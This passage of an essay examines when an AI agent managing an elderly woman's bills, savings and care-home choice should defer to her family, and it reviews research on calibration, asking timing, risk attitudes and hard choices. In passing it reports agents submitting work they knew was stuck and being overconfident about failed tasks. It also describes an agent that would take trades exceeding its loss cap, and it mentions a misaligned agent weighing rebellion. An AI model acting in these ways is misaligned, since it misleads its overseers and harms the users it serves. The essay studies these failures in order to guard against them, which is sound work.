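Fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) worked even better. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions that showed how to take the accuracy from the hint, multiply the error rate by the cost ratio, and compare the result with the cost of asking. The trained model made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it had not seen in training.

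Without the hint, the model's score fell to about 84%. It still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually choosing a figure between 75% and 85%, which was too optimistic. At a cost ratio of four, where a small error in p can change the answer, it was right only 48% to 68% of the time. A model can easily learn the formula, but knowing p is hard. Joan's agent won't be given p, and the nearest substitute is a record of how often the agent has been right about bills of the same kind.

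The experiment covered single yes-or-no predictions with fixed, known costs, and most of the models were small or already dated when the results came out. It provides good evidence that models differ unpredictably in when they escalate, but little evidence about how an agent would judge its chances of success over a long task.

### Confidence over a long task

How well a threshold works depends on the calibration and discrimination of the agent's confidence scores. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) defines calibration as the match between stated confidence and actual success, so that tasks rated at 80% succeed 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the scores separate successes from failures. An agent that reports 90% confidence for every bill, and is right about 90% of them, has perfect calibration and no discrimination. It would ask about every bill with a threshold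 of 0.98 and about none with a threshold of 0.85, so neither setting would pick out the bills that need Carol's attention.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 programming tasks. Three models attempted the tasks, and a second copy of each model estimated the chance of success before, during and after each attempt. In the estimates made after the attempts, GPT-5.2-Codex predicted a 73% success rate and achieved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% and achieved 27%. Discrimination on finished work was barely better than chance, with scores between 0.51 and 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

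Drops in confidence during the task were no more informative. Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, but by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. A rule such as "ask Carol when confidence drops" would have interrupted successful and failed runs alike.

When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewer to look for bugs instead of asking whether the work was correct, the share of failed tasks that it confidently predicted would succeed fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line fix an 85% chance of success. The fix failed because another part of the program discarded the result, a problem the bug-hunting reviewer had noticed when it gave the fix a 25% chance. Looking for bugs cost 52 cents a task, compared with 23 cents for the ordinary review.

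For GPT-5.2-Codex, however, the new instruction lowered every estimate by a similar amount, and a standard statistical correction would have improved its calibration more. Carol could make a similar correction by treating the agent's "98%" as 90% if her records show that 90% of the bills with that estimate turn out right. This would stop the overpayments, but it cannot improve discrimination. If the agent reports 98% for every bill, the correction changes them all to 90%, and Carol has to check every one.

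In a long task, accurate confidence in each step is also not enough to predict how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent is right 98% of the time at each. If the errors are independent, the whole task succeeds 0.98^10, or about 82%, of the time. If they all come from one misunderstanding that spoils every step at once, it succeeds 98% of the time. The agent's confidence in each step is equally accurate in both cases, so Carol can't work out from it which figure applies. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes this point formally and shows that errors in real runs are linked. In its tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over whole runs also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later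 steps.

Some recent methods try to estimate the chance that the whole task will succeed. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) trains a separate predictor on the complete record of a run, including how uncertain the agent was in its early steps and how its confidence changed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, instead trains the agent, a small model, to state its confidence at each step. When the task ends, the agent receives a reward of 1 minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the true chance of success. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time averages 0.910 if it reports 0.90, and 0.904 if it reports 0.98.

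In a simulated household, Hathidara's training reduced the average gap between the agent's confidence and its success from 0.42 to below 0.12. Most of the improvement came from recognizing at the start which tasks were too hard. The trained agent still had trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, so its confidence is more useful for deciding which tasks to give it than for deciding when to interrupt one.

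### When to ask during a task

An agent that is unsure at the start may become surer as it works, so waiting can be useful. Shaikh treats the decision as an optimal stopping problem in which the agent can, at each step, hand over to a human or continue and learn more. In a simulation, a rule that ignored the value of waiting handed over 68% of cases and got 93.4% right. The optimal rule handed over 40%, got 96.0% right and cost less. The simulation was designed to satisfy the theory's assumptions, but a first trial with two real coding models confirmed two of Shaikh's three predictions.

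Shaikh's model assumes that extra steps take little effort and do no harm. That is true while Joan's agent is reading old bills, but not once it starts moving money. The agent can put off a question while it is only gathering information, but it should get an answer before taking any action that is hard to undo.

Some questions lose their value much sooner than others. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary piece of information from 84 tasks and supplied it at different points during the agent's work. They counted a task as a success if at least one of three attempts worked. On one set of tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal had a success rate of 0.40. Those that learned it a tenth of the way through reached 0.78, close to the 0.80 of agents that knew it from the start. Those that learned it 30% of the way through reached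 only 0.50, and by 70% the information no longer helped. Missing input, such as which data source to use, lost its value more slowly and still helped a little at the halfway point. Agents that received it at 90% did worse than agents that never received it.

If Carol tells an agent to "sort out Mom's home insurance", the agent should ask immediately whether she wants a lower price or better cover, because every later step depends on the answer. It can ask for the policy number later, when it needs it. The models Gulati and colleagues observed did not time their questions this way. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, on average about halfway through the task, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

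Asking every question at the start would also fall short, because many gaps appear only once the work is under way. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could recover a fact only by asking about it. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the missing facts when it could explore the database, but 11% when it could see only the task description.

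### Results on newer models

When HiL-Bench was released in April 2026, the best models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when given all the facts, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. OpenAI's models rarely detected that information was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted its work anyway.

Newer models do much better. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores about 80, Claude Fable 5.2 about 77 and GPT-6 Astra about 65. GPT-5.4, one of the models in the original paper, scores about 10. The leaderboard doesn't label these scores, but they are consistent with the percentage of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts. An agent can't solve a task until it has asked about every gap, so the best models must now be finding most of the gaps.

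Carol could still expect worse results than these. The benchmark counts the best of three attempts, but her mother's bill gets paid only once. Another AI model plays the person in the benchmark, and it answers instantly and is never wrong about the missing fact. The success rate also doesn't account for how many unnecessary questions an agent asked, which is half of the trade-off that the threshold is meant to settle.

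The evidence that agents are getting better at judging how likely they are to be right is weaker than the evidence that they are getting better at finding missing facts. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, reports that calibration has improved noticeably, but discrimination has improved on some tasks and worsened on others. Discrimination scores for the 15 agents range from 0.54 to 0.75, where 0.5 is equivalent to a coin toss.

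Instructions can change how often an agent asks, but their effect is hard to predict. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu et al., 2026) tested commercial coding agents on HiL-Bench tasks in May 2026. Instructions that the agent "MUST ask" raised the success rate of OpenAI's Codex from 7% to 53%. The best instructions the study found for Anthropic's Claude Code raised its rate only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring missing answers from existing code, which made little difference to Codex. Anyone who writes "ask if you're unsure" into an agent's instructions therefore needs to test how that agent responds, and test again after changing the model.

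### What the formula takes as given

Even with a perfect estimate of p, the formula depends on three things that the agent cannot calculate.

Expected cost doesn't account for a person's attitude to risk. It treats a 0.1% chance of losing $40,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $40. Joan might understand the odds and still gladly pay far more than $40 to avoid any chance of losing her savings, as people do when they buy insurance.

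The formula also needs a single scale for everything at stake. For the electricity bill, w is a sum of money. If the agent is choosing between care homes, a mistake could harm Joan's finances, safety, friendships or independence, and someone has to decide how much of one is worth how much of another before w has a value.

Finally, p is the probability of being right, so there has to be a right answer. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested six models on moral dilemmas that may not have one. The models had to predict whom a self-driving car should save in a crash, and a prediction counted as right if it matched a survey respondent's choice. The models escalated in 68% to 100% of cases, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju consider appropriate, but Qwen3.5-9B still made the choice itself about three times in ten. If Joan's hip operation is a decision for Joan, the agent needs a rule that reserves it for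 her, because a threshold would let the agent decide whenever it was confident enough.

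## Decisions about how much risk to accept

A person's risk attitude is how much weight she gives to bad outcomes relative to good ones when the result is uncertain. The threshold formula leaves this out, so an agent using it could have complete information about what Joan wants and the probability of every outcome, but still be unable to determine whether to buy her any shares.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) uses two diners to illustrate different attitudes to risk. Nate and Kate both value dinner at a popular new restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one that takes reservations, and each thinks they have a 50% chance of getting a table at the new place. Nate tries his luck, and Kate books the mediocre one. If the better dinner is worth 10 to each of them and the other is worth 4, Nate's choice has the higher expected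 value, 5 against 4. Kate chooses differently because she would rather be sure of a decent meal, not because she has made a mistake about the food or the odds.

The same authors describe three bets:

- **Bet A:** toss a fair coin. Heads wins 10 and tails loses 1.
- **Bet B:** toss a fair coin. Heads wins 1,000,010 and tails loses 1,000,001.
- **Bet C:** draw one ball from a million. A single ball wins 5,500,000 and every other ball loses 1.

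Each bet has an expected value of 4.5 (Bet C's is higher by a millionth). The payoffs measure how much the person values each result, so they already account for extra money mattering less to the rich. Yet hardly anyone would be indifferent between the bets, because Bet B brings an enormous loss half the time and Bet C almost always loses.

### Putting caution into the sum

The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility gives bad outcomes more weight. It starts from another way of calculating an ordinary expected value: take the worst outcome, which the bettor is sure to do at least as well as, and add the possible improvement multiplied by its probability. For Bet A, that is −1 + 0.5 × 11 = 4.5. Buchak's version first puts the probability through a function, r, that represents the person's risk attitude:

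value = worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of improvement counts as 25%, and Bet A is worth −1 + 0.25 × 11 = 1.75. A person with this function would take a sure 3 instead, although 3 is less than the bet's expected value. The same function gives all three bets different values.

| Bet | Expected value | Value with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.5 | 1.75 |
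| B | 4.5 | −499,998.25 |
| C | 4.5 | About −1 |

The value of a bet with more outcomes is likewise its worst outcome plus each step up to the next outcome, with each step multiplied by r of the probability of doing at least that well. A power above 1 represents caution, a power of 1 gives the ordinary expected value, and a power below 1 represents risk-seeking. (The appendix to *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* states this rule backwards, but its worked example agrees with the figures here.) If Joan's attitude is p², a 0.1% chance of losing her $40,000 is as bad as a certain loss of $40,000 × (1 − 0.999²), or about $80. She would therefore pay up to about $80 to remove the risk, which is twice the expected loss.

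Philosophers disagree about whether a new formula is needed to explain caution. Offered a certain $1 million or a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing, most people take the certain million. Offered an 11% chance of $1 million or a 10% chance of $5 million, most take the chance of $5 million. Both choices are about whether to swap an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. Buchak's theory can explain both answers, but assigning a fixed value to each sum of money cannot. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that orthodox expected utility theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. For example, it can count the risk as part of the outcome, so that a table Kate had to gamble for is worth less to her. The dispute changes little for Joan's agent, because either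 theory requires information about Joan's attitude to risk, which no list of prices and probabilities contains.

Caution makes less sense when a decision recurs. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that many people would refuse a coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would accept a hundred of them. The hundred tosses win $12,500 on average and lose money only about 7% of the time. So the agent can go by expected cost for the utility bills, which are small and recur. More caution makes sense with Joan's savings, because at 81 she won't get a hundred chances to invest them.

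### A proxy or a tool

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two roles for an agent. A proxy stands in for its user and should take the risks she would take, so the developer tries to copy her attitude to risk as closely as possible. A tool exists to get good results. Its developer either fixes its risk attitude or offers a few versions, which the user chooses between after seeing how each has performed. They model this approach on a menu of investment portfolios from the broker Charles Schwab, with hypothetical results for 1970 to 2014.

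| Portfolio | Share in stocks | What $10,000 became | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 30% | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | 60% | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | 80% | $892,028 | 44.4% |

Which role is right depends partly on why risk attitudes matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly gambles a cautious client's retirement savings and wins. If the client was cautious only as a means of having money, she has lost nothing. If she also cares about the risks other people take with her savings, the adviser has done something she objects to, even though she is richer.

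If the AI agent is a proxy, Joan's attitude to risk governs every choice. If it is a tool, the developer decides which risks are on offer and Joan picks one, so she can't have an option the developer left out. Clatterbuck and colleagues favor the tool, partly because a faithful proxy for a reckless person would be reckless, and partly because risk attitudes are hard to measure.

### Whether people know how much risk they want

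People's risk aversion is hard to measure reliably because the results depend on the method. In experiments by Holt and Laury that Clatterbuck and colleagues review, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, and they were more cautious with real money than with imaginary money. Raising the stakes made them more cautious when the money was real but made little difference when it was imaginary. Other studies found people more risk-averse when selling a lottery ticket than when buying one. The ranking of participants from most to least cautious also changed with the method of asking. *Multiple-Item Risk Measures* (Menkhoff and Sakha, 2014) compared seven established methods and found that they explained little of people's risky behavior, although an average of the seven explained more than a single method did.

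These results are an objection to leaving the decision with Joan, because if her answer changes with the wording of the question, an agent that follows it may be acting on the wording rather than on her attitude to risk. This is a good objection to an agent that quizzes Joan about imaginary lotteries and then invests by her score for years. It is a much weaker objection to leaving the decision with her at all, because it doesn't identify anyone who knows her attitude better, and she will have to live on whatever money is left.

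Simple questions can work better than elaborate ones. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people's ratings of their own willingness to take risks, from 0 to 10, predicted their behavior in experiments with real payoffs. Attitudes to risk also differ between areas of life, so a question about Joan's savings is better than one about lotteries or flights. The agent could ask how much she could lose before wanting to stop, and separately how much must be left. If she says she could lose $8,000 of her $40,000 but wants at least $36,000 left, the agent should show her the conflict and keep to the $36,000 minimum until she resolves it.

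Human advisers can't rely on a client's stated risk tolerance alone either. Ross and Lo (2026) write in *One Size Fits None* that under investment suitability standards, a recommendation must also reflect the client's age, income, investment horizon (how long the money can stay invested) and need for ready cash. This makes the decision less dependent on how the adviser words a question about risk, because the date Joan will need the money is mostly a matter of fact.

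Ross and Lo tested whether four OpenAI models advised in this way. They gave the models 1,000 invented client profiles and a menu of 20 investment products, then worked out which profile details best predicted the recommended portfolio. For most of the models, stated risk tolerance accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive weight. For the largest, GPT-5.4, the weight was spread more evenly. A model that mostly follows stated tolerance could give Joan and a 30-year-old similar portfolios because both said they were "fairly adventurous". Reasonable advisers disagree about the right portfolio for any client, but none would disregard Joan's age. The study covers only one company's models.

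### The attitudes that models bring with them

An agent that isn't told how much risk to take will fall back on its model's default attitude to risk. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, asked nine models to choose between a sure number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none, which is worth 10 on average. When the tokens were for a human, GPT-5.6 Sol switched from the gamble to the sure amount at about 9.5, which counts as risk-neutral because the offers were in whole tokens. Claude Opus 5 switched at about 8.0 and Kimi K3 at 7.8, so both would give up around a fifth of the expected value for certainty. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, chose in much the same way whether the tokens were for a person, themselves or another AI.

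The models' attitudes to risk also shifted with the stakes. As the average value of a gamble rose from $10 to $10 million, the share of that value that Claude Sonnet 5 would give up for certainty rose from about 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's share rose from zero to about 8%. If Carol tests the agent with $500, she may not learn how it will treat $40,000. The gambles were hypothetical and had even odds, and Mikaelson and colleagues warn that the models' choices may not predict what they do as agents.

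Joan has only a limited choice of risk attitudes when she chooses between models. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared six models with 100 people on drone navigation, medical triage and investing. The models' attitudes covered a narrower range than the people's. Five of the models ranked in almost the same order of caution on all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in drone navigation and the most cautious in the other two.

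Developers can train an attitude to risk into an agent, as the tool model requires. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) did this with a written description of a cautious character. The trained agent was meant to take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100, but a 75% chance of $600 over a sure $5. The purpose was safety, because a misaligned agent that dislikes risk may prefer a deal with humans to a rebellion. The training worked best on two of the four models, and even in those it carried over only weakly to decisions about another person's money. A developer who sells a "cautious" household agent would therefore have to test it on those decisions.

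### Risk to people who have not agreed to it

Joan's willingness to take a risk applies only to her own losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that drives 30 mph over the limit because its passenger hates being late. The car lowers the passenger's risk of being late by endangering everyone else on the road. Similarly, the car rental firms in the PocketOS case lost their bookings because of a risk that somebody else had taken.

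Carol can also expose Joan to risk. For decisions on another person's behalf, Buchak proposes using that person's own attitude to risk if it is known, and otherwise the most cautious reasonable attitude. For example, a driver whose back seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but not to repair the seatbelts first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also harms people by depriving them of gains they would have wanted, and that treating losses as worse than missed gains already assumes a cautious attitude. This is a good objection in the case of a 30-year-old's pension, but the cautious default is easier to defend for Joan, who has little time to earn back a loss. Carol needs the default only if she doesn't know Joan's attitude, and she can usually ask.

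A developer may see the same risk differently from a household. Suppose 10,000 households each let their agent take the coin toss that wins $1,000 or loses $750. The developer can expect an average gain close to $125 per household, so the policy looks excellent. But about 5,000 households lose $750, and the winners don't compensate them. The underlying question is whether an agent acts for the individual user or for someone like the developer, who is responsible for all its copies. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*. Joan's household would bear its own loss, so the average across all households is the wrong basis for her decision.

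### A loss limit for Joan's savings

Joan can control how much risk she takes by setting a loss limit and letting the agent choose investments within it. Suppose she has $40,000 and expects to need $25,000 of it for help at home over the next few years. She could lose $15,000 and still pay for that help, but she says losing more than $4,000 would make her miserable. The limit should be the lower figure, because she should be both able to afford the loss and willing to bear it.

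The agent then uses the limit to work out how much to invest. The moderate portfolio's maximum loss between 1970 and 2014 was 32.3%, and $4,000 ÷ 0.323 is about $12,400. If the agent invests $12,000 in it, a repeat of that fall would cost Joan $3,876. Within the $12,000, the agent can choose funds, time the purchases and rebalance without asking her. It cannot use the other $28,000 or borrow. Joan should know that she could lose more than $4,000, because markets can fall further than they did in that period.

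Capping the amount invested is safer than telling the agent to stop once it has lost $4,000. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) analyzes agents whose task ends when their budget runs out, while the person they act for still bears any further loss. Suppose Joan is already down $3,500, and the agent finds a trade with an even chance of gaining $1,000 or losing $3,000:

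- **Joan's average result:** 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $3,000 = a loss of $1,000.
- **The agent's, if it ignores losses past the limit:** 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $500 = a gain of $250.

An agent built to maximize its own result would make the trade. The broker's system should therefore block any trade whose worst plausible loss would exceed the cap.

### When to reopen the limit

Joan should also set a warning point, say a loss of $3,000, at which the agent stops buying and contacts her. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that an agent report how likely a bad outcome was and ask whether the user still wants decisions like that one. Her answer will be better evidence of how much risk she accepts than anything she said beforehand, because she will have actually lost money. If she wants less risk, the agent can act on that immediately, but it should wait a few days before raising the limit, in case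 she is only trying to win the money back.

The limit should also be reviewed when the facts behind it change. A hip operation or a move to a care home could mean Joan needs the $12,000 within months, which leaves no time for shares to recover from a fall. An inheritance would change how much she can afford to lose, though perhaps not how much she is willing to lose.

A new model is another reason, even if Joan's circumstances stay the same. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found Claude more risk-seeking than GPT and Gemini. In Mikaelson and colleagues' tests the following year, Claude Opus 5 was considerably more cautious than GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests differed, so the models may have changed less than the results suggest, but Carol can't assume that an updated model will invest the way the old one did.

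Repeated exceptions can change a limit without anyone deciding to change it. *SPEAR* (2026), a set of principles for keeping agents aligned with their users, gives the example of a worker who lets an agent charge a personal card once because the company account is unavailable. The agent suggests the card again, the worker keeps accepting, and the workaround becomes routine. If Joan lets her agent go $1,000 over the cap for one purchase, that permission should expire with the purchase, and a second request should prompt her to reconsider the cap.

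## Decisions between competing priorities

Joan could set a loss limit for her savings because the gains and losses were all in dollars. She has no common unit for comparing two care homes. Home A has nurses on duty all night and an excellent inspection record, but it is an hour from her friends. Home B has fewer staff but is around the corner from them. Suppose Joan has visited both, read the inspection reports, and thinks neither is better. Many philosophers think her agent would be wrong to treat the homes as tied and pick one, and also wrong to assume that one is better and keep looking for the fact that proves it.

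### The small-improvement test

In *Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2017) describes a hard choice as one in which each option is better in some respects and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. To show that this differs from a tie, she imagines a diner who tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. Adding whipped cream definitely makes the pie tastier. If the sorbet and the plain pie had been equally tasty, the pie with cream would have to be tastier than the sorbet. But the diner may still find neither tastier, in which case the sorbet and the plain pie were not equally tasty.

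Joan can try the same test by imagining that Home A starts a weekly concert she would enjoy. If she is still torn, the homes weren't tied, because the concert would have broken a tie. Two pharmacies that sell the same tablets at the same price are tied, since a dollar off at one would be enough to decide between them, so the agent can safely pick either.

Chang calls options like the two homes "on a par", meaning that they are in the same neighborhood of value overall but very different in kind. Other philosophers call them incommensurable. Chang uses that word only for things that have no common unit of measurement, and points out that lacking a unit doesn't by itself make a choice hard. No unit measures both a slice of pie and a lifetime's achievement, but it is easy to say which is worth more.

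### Whether the answer exists but is unknown

A minority of philosophers, known as epistemicists, hold that in a hard choice one option is better or the two are exactly equal, but people don't know which. Chang replies that a diner is the authority on what tastes good to her right now, so there is no hidden fact about tastiness for her to discover. She also argues that people can be certain enough to act without perfect knowledge. Someone can be sure enough that she turned off the kitchen lights to carry on to work, and just as sure that neither of two careers is better.

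The dessert example shows that some choices are hard even when the chooser isn't ignorant of anything relevant. It is weaker evidence about care homes, because Joan knows her present tastes first-hand but can only guess how she will feel after a year in Home B. Chang extends her conclusion from simple cases to complicated ones by analogy, which leaves open whether Joan's choice would still be hard if she knew more. The agent should therefore start by finding out what it can, for example by looking up how often staff leave each home or arranging a trial week. If the trial week settles Joan's mind, the choice was hard only because she lacked information.

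If she is still torn afterward, the dispute makes little difference to what the agent should do next. Even if epistemicists are right that there is a correct balance between safety and friendship, nobody has told the agent what it is. Their view matters more in the long run, because a much better-informed agent might find that balance, and the decision would then be suitable for a threshold. On Chang's view, even that agent couldn't find a correct balance, because none exists.

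### The case for handing hard choices to people

Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, accepts that machines will increasingly make choices for people and asks that they recognize hard ones and pass them on. She thinks a machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain, when its options can't be compared, or when a vague concept leaves the answer open. It may not do so in a hard choice, at least on the basis of how the options compare. (Saving time is a separate kind of reason, so her view doesn't oblige an agent to consult Joan about every pudding.)

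In *Hard Choices*, Chang argues that when the existing reasons favor neither option, a person can create a new reason by committing to something an option offers. If Joan commits to her friendships, the short walk to Home B counts for more, and she may then have most reason to move there. A coin toss can't create such a reason, so on this account it is not a good substitute for her decision. Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, reports Chang's answer to the objection that an agent could predict what Joan would commit to. Chang accepts that it could, but says a prediction isn't a commitment. Even if the agent correctly predicts that Joan would choose her friends and books Home B, she has still not committed to anything.

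Chang also acknowledges that people often "drift" into an option because it is the easiest or would please their parents, and she considers drifting rational. Passing the choice to Joan therefore doesn't guarantee that she will commit to anything, but it does make the choice hers. Why that matters is a question about personal values.

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) draws a stronger conclusion from Chang's theory: hard choices set a limit on AI that greater intelligence will not remove. Machine learning needs an objective function, a formula that reduces everything good and bad about a result to one number. One number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, so no objective function can represent two options that are on a par.

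Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that must treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three plausible conditions generally can't all hold at once. Goodman considers the competing definitions to be on a par. He argues that only people can commit to one of them, and that delegating such a choice to AI is "not only impossible, it is unconscionable". In his view, an AI system can apply the definition once people have chosen it.

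The proof shows only that a designer has to give up at least one kind of fairness. One definition could still be better than the others for a particular job. "Impossible" also needs qualifying, since an agent with access to Joan's email could accept a room at Home B in seconds, although if Chang is right, it can't commit on her behalf. Chang proposes a system that detects a hard choice and stops, and the limits of a single number don't rule that out.

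### Why the usual methods miss hard choices

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) explains why noticing is difficult by examining the two main ways AI systems handle several goals at once. One is a weighted sum, which multiplies each option's score for each goal by that goal's importance and adds the results. The other is a Pareto front, the set of options that can't be improved on for one goal without a loss on another.

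Suppose Joan and Carol score the homes out of 10:

- **Home A:** safety 8, closeness to friends 5.
- **Home B:** safety 6, closeness to friends 8.

If safety has weight w and closeness has the remaining 1 − w, Home A wins when

8w + 5(1 − w) > 6w + 8(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 0.6

With any single weight, the sum ranks one home higher or, at exactly 0.6, ties them. It can't represent the possibility that neither home is better and they aren't equal either.

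A Pareto front has the opposite fault, because it leaves too much undecided. Both homes are on it, since each beats the other at something. A Home C that scored 2 for safety and 8.5 for closeness would also be on the front, because it would be the closest of the three, although it would clearly be a bad choice for Joan. Two options that are equally good overall can also both be on the front. Knowing that options are on the front therefore doesn't show whether the choice between them is hard, easy or a tie. *The Specification Trap* (2025) adds that a system that has to act must still pick one option from the front. It can use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, but asking every time isn't practical for a system that makes many decisions.

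Joan's agent runs on a language model, which can write a thoughtful paragraph about why a choice is difficult. Wang doesn't count this as identifying a hard choice, because the model is predicting text, not weighing goals of its own. Measuring how evenly the model spreads its probabilities between the options doesn't help either, since a tie or missing information can also produce an even spread. Joan cares less about the philosophical point than about whether the agent reliably stops, and Wang accepts that a model could in principle learn to predict which choices people find hard. This is difficult to learn because records of what people chose rarely show how hard they found the choice.

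Models often give a uniform answer where people are divided. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) put ten dilemmas to 1,649 American adults and 23 models. Each person saw every dilemma twice, with the options in reverse order the second time. In a case about replacing chemotherapy with an alternative treatment, 62% of the people who answered consistently put honesty ahead of the user's autonomy, compared with 99% of the models' consistent answers. Between 12% and 27% of people changed sides, depending on the dilemma, and they took longer on the dilemmas where they switched. These results are only indirect evidence about hard choices, because people can disagree with one another while each finds the decision easy, and nobody could answer "I can't decide". Newer models have since replaced those in the study.

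### Three consequences for alignment

Wang identifies three problems that this causes for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values.

The blockage problem is that there may be no correct weights to give the system. Wang imagines a case in which every ethics expert is completely certain that several different weightings of efficiency and fairness are acceptable. A system that needs exact weights would still have to favor one, and would treat a choice that all the experts consider hard as if it were settled. More research or better voting methods would not help, because the experts have nothing left to discover or disagree about.

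The untrustworthiness problem comes from Jean-Paul Sartre's story about a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. People would distrust a student who found this choice easy, and Wang thinks they may reasonably distrust a machine that finds every choice easy. This is the weakest of the three problems because, as Wang concedes, people have long let ordinary software make decisions for them without expecting it to find any of them hard.

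The unreliability problem arises when an agent learns from a person's past choices. If Joan moves to Home B, the record won't show whether she preferred it all along, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it by thinking about what she wanted. The agent may conclude that she ranks friendship above safety and apply that ranking when it chooses her next home-help service.

One remedy is to let people say that they can't decide. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person whose priorities can conflict, and show how forced choices between two options can hide the conflict. In their simulations, a system that accepted reports of indecision needed considerably fewer questions to learn what the person wanted, even when the reports didn't separate conflict from indifference. Wang doubts that most people could make that distinction without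 training, but the simulations suggest that they may not need to. Joan could answer "I can't decide", and the agent could then offer a slightly better version of one option to find out whether she is indifferent or torn.

### When people should not step in

Wang agrees with Chang and Goodman that current AI agents can't identify hard choices, but finds their case incomplete. Chang doesn't specify which kinds of AI she means, and Goodman, who wrote before ChatGPT, covers only two branches of machine learning. Both define hard choices in terms of reasons for acting, although software doesn't respond to reasons. Chang also doesn't explain why a machine that chooses for people must recognize hard choices when older software never did.

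Wang also complains that they offer no constructive proposal. Chang has since partly answered this with a project described in *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law. Her team is building recruitment software that refers hard choices between candidates to the hiring committee, and an app that helps people work through their own hard choices. The one-year project is small and uses simplified models, so it can't yet show that the approach works in practice.

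The most important disagreement for anyone deploying an agent is about how often people should step in. Chang would have the machine stop and wait for a person whenever it meets a hard choice. Wang points out that a self-driving car may meet many hard choices on a single trip, as it trades its passengers' progress against small risks to other people. Handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and could cause a crash. Wang would focus instead on choices that are infrequent and can wait. Joan's choice of a care home meets both conditions, since she will probably make it only once and has weeks to decide.

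### Testing the two care homes

Wang suggests that an agent could recognize a hard choice by scoring the options with several reasonable sets of weights. The idea comes from the philosophers Hájek and Rabinowicz, who hold that two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. They compare a person torn between options to a jury whose members rank them differently. If every set of weights favors the same option, the agent chooses it. If every set scores the options as equal, the agent can pick either. If the sets give different results, the choice is hard and the agent passes it to a human.

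Suppose Joan thinks any weight on safety from 0.5 to 0.7 is reasonable. The table gives the total for each home and for a version of Home A with a slightly better safety score of 8.2.

| Weight on safety | Home A | Home A, safety 8.2 | Home B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.50 | 6.60 | 7.00 |
| 0.6 | 6.80 | 6.92 | 6.80 |
| 0.7 | 7.10 | 7.24 | 6.60 |

Home B wins at a weight of 0.5 and Home A wins at 0.7, so the verdict is split and the family decides. The improvement to Home A lowers the crossing point from 0.6 to about 0.58, which is still inside the range, so the verdict stays split. The decision therefore meets the small-improvement test for a hard choice. An improvement large enough to raise Home A's safety score above 9 would settle it, because Home A would then win at every weight. Home C loses to both of the others at every weight, so the agent can drop it without asking.

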